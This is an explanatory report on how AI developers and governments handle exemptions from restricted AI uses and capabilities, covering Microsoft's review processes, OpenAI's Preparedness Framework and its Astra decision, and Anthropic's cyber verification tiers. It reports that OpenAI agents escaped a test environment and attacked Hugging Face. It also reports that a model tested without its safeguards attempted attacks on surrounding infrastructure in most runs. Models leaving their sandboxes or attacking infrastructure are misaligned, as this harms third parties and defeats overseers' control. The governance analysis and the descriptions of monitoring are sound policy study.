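# Exemption and escalation processes for restricted AI capabilities and uses

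## What an exemption process is and what it has to do

AI developers and governments forbid some uses of AI and block some of what models can do. Many of them also run an exemption process, a procedure through which a particular applicant can get permission for something that is forbidden to everyone else. Computer security shows why such a process is needed. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems and report the weaknesses, may ask a model for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A criminal may send the same request. The exploit is dual-use, meaning that it is useful to both of them, so a developer that considers only the request must either block the tester or help the criminal. Adding "I have the owner's permission" to the prompt changes little, since the criminal can type that too. The evidence that distinguishes them is outside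 the conversation and includes who they are, whom they work for and whether the owner of the target system has signed a contract. An exemption process gathers that evidence and gives it to someone who can decide whether to grant permission.

### The terms

In this report, an exemption is permission for a named applicant or use that a general rule or safeguard would otherwise block. "Exception" means the same thing. For example, if the developer lets the tester's firm obtain exploits but still blocks the public from doing so, the firm has an exemption.

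A waiver is an official's decision to lift the duty to carry out a safeguard or review in a particular case. For example, the head of an agency may let a system go into service without the test that normally comes first. American lawyers use the word more widely, for almost any official lifting of a legal requirement, and they do not all distinguish waivers from exemptions in the same way. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions*, a 2017 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, distinguishes them by the source of the agency's power. An agency grants a "waiver" where Congress has expressly authorised it to excuse someone and an "exemption" where the authority is only implicit.

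Derogation is the European Union's legal term for a permitted departure from a rule. Legislators can write one into the law itself, so it may cover a whole class of cases without anyone applying. Escalation means passing a request or a doubtful case to someone with more authority or expertise, who may well refuse it. Trusted access is a standing programme in which the developer vets users and gives those who pass a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work and OpenAI's Daybreak tiers are examples. These users often get reduced refusals, a setting in which fewer requests are blocked by the model or by its safety classifier, a separate automated system that screens requests and answers. One case can involve several of these. For example, the tester applies to a trusted-access programme, a junior reviewer is unsure about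 her and escalates, and her firm receives an exemption.

Granting an exemption is different from choosing not to enforce a rule. *In Defense of Big Waiver* (Barron and Rakoff, 2013), a study of American statutes that let agencies set aside requirements Congress has enacted, describes the difference this way: "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." An agency that declines to prosecute leaves the prohibition in force and can still bring a case until the time limit runs out, whereas a waiver makes the conduct lawful for as long as the waiver lasts. Similarly, when a developer notices a forbidden use and does nothing, the user has no permission to rely on, and the developer has set no conditions that it could later enforce.

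### The life of a request

A restriction has to be definite enough that an applicant can name the part she wants lifted. The drafters also have to decide which parts nobody may lift. Barron and Rakoff consider the No Child Left Behind Act, the American school-funding law of 2002, well designed in this respect. It let the Secretary of Education waive any requirement of the relevant chapter except for ten listed kinds, including those on civil rights and on the distribution of funds to the states.

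The next step is the application, and the process has to define who may apply. Under the school law, state and local education agencies and Indian tribes could apply, and the ordinary rules stayed in force for those that did not. Applicants had to explain in writing how lifting a requirement would raise the quality of teaching and improve pupils' results. They also had to set measurable goals and say how they would measure them each year. A written justification also records what the permission was for, which is needed to show later that the holder has gone beyond it.

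Vetting checks whether the applicant and her statement are genuine. For the penetration tester, that could mean proof of identity, confirmation from her employer and the contract for the job. Vetting is separate from the decision, because an honest applicant may want something too dangerous to give to anybody. The decision-maker is either one official or an approval chain, a sequence of people or bodies that must all agree. They can grant the request, refuse it or grant less than the applicant wanted, and they need a standard for choosing. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, set a demanding standard for states that wanted to replace parts of the federal scheme with their own. The Secretary of Health and Human Services could approve a state's plan only after finding that it would give coverage at least as comprehensive and as affordable, to a comparable number of residents,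 without increasing the federal deficit.

An exemption normally carries conditions. Some limit its scope, such as to one model or to systems that the client owns. Others are compensating controls, which are safeguards the applicant accepts in exchange for the exemption, such as logging, a hardware key for signing in, or human review of the output. These controls can conflict with the customer's other arrangements, such as zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the developer does not store the customer's requests and answers, so it has little to inspect if it later suspects misuse.

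Permissions should also end. Waivers under the school law lasted at most four years, and the Secretary could extend one only after determining that it had been effective. An approver may also withdraw a permission early because the holder has broken a condition, the job is finished, or the capability has turned out to be more dangerous than the approver thought. A developer that controls the account can withdraw permission in minutes, but an agency may have to give notice and reasons first.

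The last elements are appeal and the public record, which hurried drafters tend to leave out. Barron and Rakoff's example of bad design is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which gave the Secretary of Homeland Security sole discretion to waive any legal requirement as necessary to build a fence along the Mexican border quickly. A waiver took effect when it was published in the government's official gazette, and the Secretary had no duty to explain it. Challengers could bring only constitutional claims, and if they lost in the trial court they could appeal only to the Supreme Court, which could decline to hear the case. The public could see that a waiver existed but could not learn from the record how the Secretary had weighed the fence against the purposes of the laws being waived.

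### Why rules have exceptions

Writing a better rule rarely removes the need for an exemption process. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal theorist Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for a reason. The reason for a minimum driving age is that only responsible people should drive, and the age of sixteen is a rough proxy for responsibility. The rule covers too much, because it keeps careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and too little, because it lets some reckless older drivers onto it. Even a rule that seems to fit its reason perfectly may give the wrong result in a situation that its drafters could not have imagined.

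A block on exploit requests stops legitimate security testers, and it also misses criminals who ask for the same code in harmless-looking pieces. An exemption fixes only the first problem, because vetting testers doesn't help the classifier detect disguised requests.

Schauer also compares two ways of correcting a rule. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can let in a guide dog, or it can extend the rule to keep out bears and pigs. The restaurant seems to claim less authority when it lets the guide dog in, but Schauer warns that this impression depends on whether one already thinks it is worse for officials to use their power wrongly or to hold back wrongly. With dangerous capabilities, granting the exemption is the step that can put an exploit into the wrong hands, so it is hardly the more modest option.

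The alternative to having a rule is to judge every request on its merits, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. He doesn't consider it incoherent, but it gives up the force of a rule. In his account, a rule gives the decider a reason to follow it even where following it produces the wrong result. If any good argument can defeat it, it is only a rule of thumb. Between the two he places rule-sensitive particularism, in which the decider looks for the best result in each case but also weighs the value of having a rule. A conscientious exemption officer does something close to this. She asks whether this tester would do good work with the exploit, and also what would happen to the block if she approved everyone with an equally persuasive request.

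How much freedom a reviewer has depends on her instructions. Schauer contrasts a police officer who may ticket only those driving above fifty-five miles an hour with one whose orders are to "ensure safe driving". An exemption process can easily combine the two, with a classifier that applies a fixed category and a reviewer with a loose mandate who decides who is exempt from it. Written criteria for approval tighten the reviewer's mandate, but they will fit some new cases badly.

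Legal philosophers disagree about whether rules are by nature open to exceptions. In *The Exception Proves the Rule*, Holton defends a reading of H. L. A. Hart on which a legal rule can bind even though nobody can list all its exceptions. Schauer (2011) replies in *On the Open Texture of Law* that this openness is a feature of certain rules in certain legal systems, not a necessary part of law. If Schauer is right, people drafting AI restrictions can choose a prohibition without exemptions, and "every rule has its exceptions" is not a reason to grant one.

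Barron and Rakoff, writing about who should hold the power to grant exceptions, distinguish "little waiver" from "big waiver". Little waiver handles the rare case that the legislature did not want to spell out, such as the Agriculture Secretary's power to let grain leave the country uninspected in an emergency. Big waiver lets an agency displace the heart of a statute. They defend big waiver because Congress can commit itself to a detailed scheme when it knows that an agency can correct it later. The scheme then serves as a baseline, and an agency told to do something at least as effective as the statute is more tightly constrained than one told only to do something effective.

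Barron and Rakoff pair this defence with a duty to explain. Unless the statute provides otherwise, the agency would have to show, from present facts, that departing from the rule serves the statute's purposes better than keeping to it. A change of government would not be reason enough, but the agency would not have to prove that the legislature had made a mistake. Anyone approving an AI exemption can similarly ask whether it serves the purpose of the restriction or some other purpose the approver favours. An exemption from a rule against cyberattacks serves the rule's purpose if it lets a tester find security holes before criminals do, but not if it lets a customer skip the checks because it is large.

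### The case against discretion

Barron and Rakoff, who are sympathetic to waivers, concede that legislators can take credit for a strict law while counting on someone else to cancel it. A company can similarly announce a firm prohibition in public and relax it customer by customer in private.

National Affairs' *Government by Waiver* goes much further and ranks the practice among the most serious challenges to the rule of law. It argues that open coercion at least sets the state and private business against each other, whereas the power to grant waivers binds them together, because a firm whose existence depends on an official's favour will court the official and will not oppose abuse. The argument is also relevant to AI developers, both when they grant access and when they seek it, though a customer who can switch to a competing model is less dependent than a firm that cannot choose another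 government.

Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) make a more measured case in *Unrules*, their word for waivers, exemptions and other tools regulators use to lift or limit obligations. They accept that unrules can spare firms pointless burdens and save public money, but warn that too much discretion invites undue business influence. They count about one word in federal law that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. They also say that administrative law restrains regulators less when they lift obligations than when they impose them. The word count measures how common unrules are in legal texts, but not how often officials use them or whether insiders get more than their share.

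A refused applicant can complain, but the people whom a bad approval puts at risk usually do not know that anyone applied. The approver therefore hears mostly from applicants, especially those who can afford to prepare a good application. If the approver is a company selling access, it also earns money by approving applications.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell a legitimate waiver from one that defeats the rule's purpose. In July 2012 the Obama administration invited states to apply for waivers from some requirements of the main federal welfare programme. The health department said it would approve only plans that would move recipients into work more effectively. According to a review in Jotwell, Mitt Romney's presidential campaign accused the President of gutting the welfare law and its work requirements. Only figures on how many recipients found work under a waiver could have shown which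 side was right.

### Four tests

This reference uses four tests of its own to help judge whether an exemption process is still meaningful. No law or company policy prescribes them as a set. They draw on the arguments above and on advice from ACUS, which encourages agencies to set standards and procedures for approvals and to seek public comment on them. The Regulatory Review's *How Agencies Should Use Waivers and Exemptions* summarises the advice as also favouring equal treatment of applicants, durations that the agency announces in advance, and explanations of decisions.

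1. The approvers refuse or narrow some requests. If everyone who asks gets everything, the restriction has become a form to fill in. An approval rate near 100 per cent is a warning and no more than that, because weak candidates may never apply and staff may talk an applicant down before she files anything.

2. Someone enforces the conditions. This takes a means of noticing a breach as well as a willingness to act on one. A ban on attacking third parties is worth little if the developer keeps no logs, and a suspended account tells an observer more than a paragraph in the terms of use.

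3. Renewal is a fresh decision. The approver looks at what the holder did with the permission and at whether the original reason still holds, as the school law required before any extension. Where a permission rolls over automatically, the first decision may be the only one that anybody ever makes, and with AI models the capability behind it may have grown a good deal in the meantime.

4. An outsider can check the record. The outsider might be a court, an auditor, a legislative committee or the public, and the record has to include reasons, which the border-fence notices did not have to give. Secrecy has good grounds in some of this work, since a list of approved testers would interest criminals. But a developer can publish how many people applied, how many it turned down and on what grounds without naming one of them.

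## Internal escalation at Microsoft and OpenAI

Before any customer can apply for an exemption, a company has to decide what to sell, to whom and with which safeguards. Engineers and sales staff settle most of these questions under written rules, and they refer products or contracts that the rules don't clearly cover to colleagues with more authority. Microsoft's procedure is built mainly around uses, so its staff ask whether AI should do a particular job for a particular customer. OpenAI's is built around models, and its executives ask whether a new system is too dangerous to release and who should get which parts of it.

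### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three triggers for a Sensitive Uses review. The first is a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides which patients get care first. The second is significant physical or psychological injury, which a faulty factory safety alarm could cause. The third is a threat to human rights, as with cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble. Any one of these is enough to require a review, whether it could result from intended use or foreseeable misuse.

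A team building a system for a sensitive use must notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted uses" and "unsupported uses". The Office imposes specific limits on restricted uses. Unsupported uses are those that the system wasn't designed or tested for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. A team can therefore still pursue a sensitive use if it goes through the extra steps.

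The Office then works on the case with product engineers and with the staff who build systems for customers. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls this "hands-on counseling", which suggests that the Office advises a project as it develops more than it rules on it. The Office sits under a Responsible AI Council led by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The Council's members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, and the company's leaders hold oversight meetings with it every quarter. A committee of the board also hears regularly from the people in charge of the programme. But Microsoft does not say, in its description of the reviews, who makes the final decision if the Office and a sales team disagree.

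A review can end in advice, extra safeguards or a refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company claimed to have declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. The best-known refusal predates the present programme. Reuters reported in April 2019 that Microsoft had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said the software would have led police to stop innocent women and members of minorities too often, because its training data was mostly pictures of white men.

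Microsoft counts more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30 per cent of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, about 21 per cent were for health care and life sciences and 10 per cent for financial services. The company uses the same figure of 450 for cases "submitted" and for "reviews". It sorts the cases by technology and customer but does not report their results, including how many the reviewers turned down.

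A separate and much larger group of nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features also went through checks before release in the same year. Employees answer a few factual questions about each one, and software uses the answers to assign the requirements the team must meet. This saves experts from reading every file, but it relies on accurate answers from people who want to ship a product. Microsoft says it has added quality control to this step.

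### Limited Access: faces and voices

Microsoft's Limited Access policy is closer to what this report calls an exemption process, because a named customer applies for something that the public cannot have. In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before using its facial recognition service, and it gave existing customers a year to apply. Applicants choose from a list of approved uses, such as verifying a person's identity or opening a door without a badge, and agree to keep to the uses they chose. Custom Neural Voice, which makes a synthetic copy of someone's voice, requires a similar application and a recording in which the speaker consents to the copy.

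Microsoft also withdrew the features that claimed to infer a person's emotions, age or gender from a photograph. It made an exception for its own Seeing AI, an app that tells blind people what is around them, because it considered the features valuable there and said it could control how the app used them.

American police departments cannot apply at all. Smith promised in June 2020 that Microsoft would not sell them facial recognition until Congress passed a law on it grounded in human rights, and the company's terms came to forbid use of the service "by or for" them. The word "for" extends the ban to contractors who run the software on a department's behalf. In May 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban on facial recognition for American police to its rules for the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models. Schauer thinks drafters are free to choose prohibitions without exemptions,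 as Microsoft did here. Reviewers do not have to judge how trustworthy each police force is, but the ban also excludes a department that wants only to identify a missing child.

For everyone else, the policy depends on what applicants say they will do. Microsoft can check a proposed use against its list, but it is much less able to find out what later happens in a customer's account.

### The Israeli military unit

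In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May 2025, after employee protests and press reports, it announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. Microsoft also disclosed that it had in effect granted exemptions after the Hamas attack of October 2023. It had given the Israeli government special access beyond its commercial agreements to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and denying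 others. The public did not learn how many requests it had approved or what standard it had applied.

After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Smith told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including evidence about the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The reviewers had read the company's own accounts, documents and messages but not the customer's data. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not obtain because of its customer privacy commitments.

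The first review missed the storage of a population's intercepted phone calls, at least partly because it addressed the narrower question of whether someone had used a cloud service to choose targets. A Sensitive Uses review might also have missed this. Mass surveillance plainly fits the human rights trigger, but the programme reviews AI technologies that Microsoft's own teams build or adapt. When a customer buys ordinary storage and fills it with recordings, no engineer has an obvious reason to file a report.

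Microsoft enforced its terms against a powerful customer about seven weeks after the story appeared, so the ban on mass surveillance had some effect. However, journalists discovered the breach, rather than the company's own monitoring. Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. That may help an employee who already knows about a troubling contract, but it doesn't help anyone see what a customer has stored.

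### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

At OpenAI, formal escalation starts with tests of a new model. The second version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers risks of "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is rated Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and adequate safeguards are then required even during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations, in which it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

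OpenAI staff first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a closer investigation, such as attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk.

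The SAG can then ask for more testing or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. Staff may rely on "trust-based access" as a safeguard, arguing that the people who receive the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. A company can therefore use an exemption programme to justify releasing a model at all, though poor vetting weakens that justification.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary,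 and no other body in the approval chain can overrule the chief executive. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, and may report suspected violations.

How good the safeguards must be is largely a matter of judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, welcomes the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but it calls these illustrations and sets no pass mark, so two members of the SAG could read the same Safeguards Report and honestly disagree about whether it is good enough.

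OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements in an area where another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

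The argument for this clause is that a block achieves little when anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold, and "more protective than the other developer" is easy to meet if the other developer has almost no protections. The duty to announce the change is the most useful condition for outsiders, because they at least learn that a requirement has changed. OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained its decision about Astra.

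### The decision on Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated Critical in any category. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

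On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor the model for dangerous actions wherever it worked as an agent.

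OpenAI was already under pressure after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold.

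The designation followed on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

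OpenAI judged in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past Astra's own refusals, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and on investigating accounts. In another test, staff gave the models extremely hard tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and a model that behaves well in them may behave differently when it meets a temptation the testers did not anticipate.

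OpenAI planned a general release of Astra with strong safeguards. Access for advanced cybersecurity work would go first to a small group of testers, then to approved defenders through Daybreak, OpenAI's tiered programme for such users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might wrongly flag ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might then have to review the flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface would stop.

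It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own rules. For a Critical model, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI still described this update as forthcoming. On 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra.

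In OpenAI's defense, it had not yet found Astra to be Critical, it had stopped much of the work, and its post of 1 September explained what protection a Critical model needs. But the post describes protections for one model and does not set a general standard that outsiders could use to check the next one. OpenAI also announced the standard for Astra on the same day as its finding that Astra met it, which left outsiders no time to object. None of OpenAI's three posts mentioned the SAG, so readers could not tell what the group had recommended or whether the chief executive had accepted its advice.

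### Reviewers on the company's payroll

The Astra case also shows why companies want to keep these decisions internal. OpenAI imposed restrictions within days of new test results, while an outside body would first have needed access to an unreleased model. Internal staff can respond even faster to a single alarm. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models.

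Internal reviewers can also cost their employer money by delaying a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release is better evidence that the process works than any description of its stages.

One objection to internal review is that the reviewers work for the company that wants the sale or the launch. At Microsoft, vice presidents responsible for sales sit on the Council that oversees the programme. At OpenAI, the person who decides on a release also appoints the people who advise on it. This matters even if reviewers are honest, because a reviewer who delays a product must justify the delay to colleagues whose targets depend on that product.

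California made a similar accusation in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The company can also reorganise its reviewers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that research leaders for each kind of risk all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate senior staff now handle biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement may bring more expertise to each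 assessment, but outsiders cannot know whether it makes a warning easier to overrule.

OpenAI's formal steps were changing too. In September, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas the 2025 framework has the group assess every covered deployment. The looser wording may only reflect the larger number of decisions, many of them about training, but it leaves unclear which ones the group must see.

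OpenAI's main response to the criticism that it judges itself is to use outside assessors. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and in November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

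The terms on publication are stronger than those on access. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use, so they do not cover how OpenAI chooses which customers receive Astra's full cyber capabilities.

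## Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a published procedure for giving security professionals more help with cybersecurity than the public gets. Those whose work Claude blocks can apply to its Cyber Verification Program (CVP), a trusted-access scheme. If Anthropic approves an application, it loosens the cybersecurity safety classifiers on the applicant's account. Safeguards for other fields, such as biology, stay in place, and the customer must still follow Anthropic's general Usage Policy.

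### What an applicant can unlock

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help page in use in July 2026, divides blocked requests into two categories. Prohibited uses are almost always malicious and have little or no defensive value. Examples are large-scale data theft and writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. High-risk dual-use work includes exploiting software flaws and building attack tools, which defenders also do for legitimate reasons. The classifiers blocked both by default, but customers could apply to have the dual-use blocks lifted. The page says no "self-serve application" would unlock prohibited uses, which leaves room for exceptions arranged in some other way.

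In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published longer lists of prohibited and high-risk dual-use activities for Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public with stricter blocks than earlier ones. It prohibited activities that would help attackers far more than defenders, such as developing malware, sabotaging power or water systems, and attacking the shared systems that direct internet traffic. High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, exploit development, and security assessments of industrial controls, telephone networks and payment systems. Anthropic said it expected to block the dual-use work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.

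Anthropic also deliberately blocks many requests it considers low-risk, such as some searches for flaws that other tools can already find. This "safety margin" catches more disguised attacks but causes more false alarms. Some customers therefore need an exemption for work that Anthropic considers low-risk.

The line between prohibited and dual-use work is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic has since moved it or at least described it differently. In the Fable lists, Anthropic conceded that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. Red teams, which imitate real attackers to test whether an organisation would notice, can hardly do their job without them. By early December 2026, the online version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had a much shorter list of activities banned for every member: mass destruction of data or devices,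 denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent.

Malware development is not on that list, but Anthropic presents the list as examples, so the omission does not mean it is permitted. A red team that needs realistic test malware therefore cannot tell from the list whether an approval would cover the work.

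### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first distributed its strongest cyber capabilities by choosing the recipients itself. On 7 April, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would receive Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. It also gave the model to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before criminals got similar models.

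In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and health care companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was still not releasing Mythos generally because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards that were strong and precise enough.

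The Trump administration restricted access to the next version, Mythos 5, that same month, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter opposing the move, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored access for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

Selective access gives the developer power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that defenders now compete partly on which models they can use, and that OpenAI's trusted-access programme has the same effect. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. Their smaller competitors had no comparable way to get access to Mythos, since the April announcement mentioned an application process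 only for maintainers of open-source software.

The partners used the access as intended. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. More than 33,000 of the flaws are rated critical or high severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times greater, because it surveyed only some of the partners. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners classified their findings differently. The totals also count flaws found, and defenders may have repaired far fewer.

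People outside the chosen group may also have gained access. In April the security practitioner Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, wrote that Mythos was available only to select companies, "except for when it's not". This seems to allude to unauthorised use, but he gave no details. Careful selection of partners does little to stop an outsider who obtains a partner's login, so a programme like this also depends on how well its members protect their accounts.

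### From one level of access to three

Anthropic opened the CVP on 16 April, when it released Claude Opus 4.7 with new classifiers that screened requests for dangerous cyber content. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, quotes the company as saying it would use what it learned from these safeguards to work towards a broad release of models as capable as Mythos. The CVP had a single level of access, which lifted the blocks on dual-use work with the Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos.

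Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail of 2 September to one successful applicant, lifted the default block on penetration testing, red teaming and similar work for a single account. It permitted only the uses the applicant had described. The account could therefore probably do more than its holder was allowed to, and Anthropic had to rely on monitoring to notice any use beyond those limits.

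On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP into one programme with three tiers. Applicants for any tier can now get Mythos models, but the blocks differ by tier. The table gives the terms in force in early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, simulated attacks, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
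| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Glasswing members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for the models they already use. This avoids interrupting useful work, but it also places the partners Anthropic originally chose in a tier where newcomers face a close review. Anthropic automatically evaluates existing CVP members for the newer models. Its help pages give no end date for access in any tier, so a member may never have to justify its access again unless something goes wrong.

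### How an application works

An administrator applies once for the whole organisation through an online portal. Anthropic asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and also verifies the person applying. An independent researcher applies as an individual and needs a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

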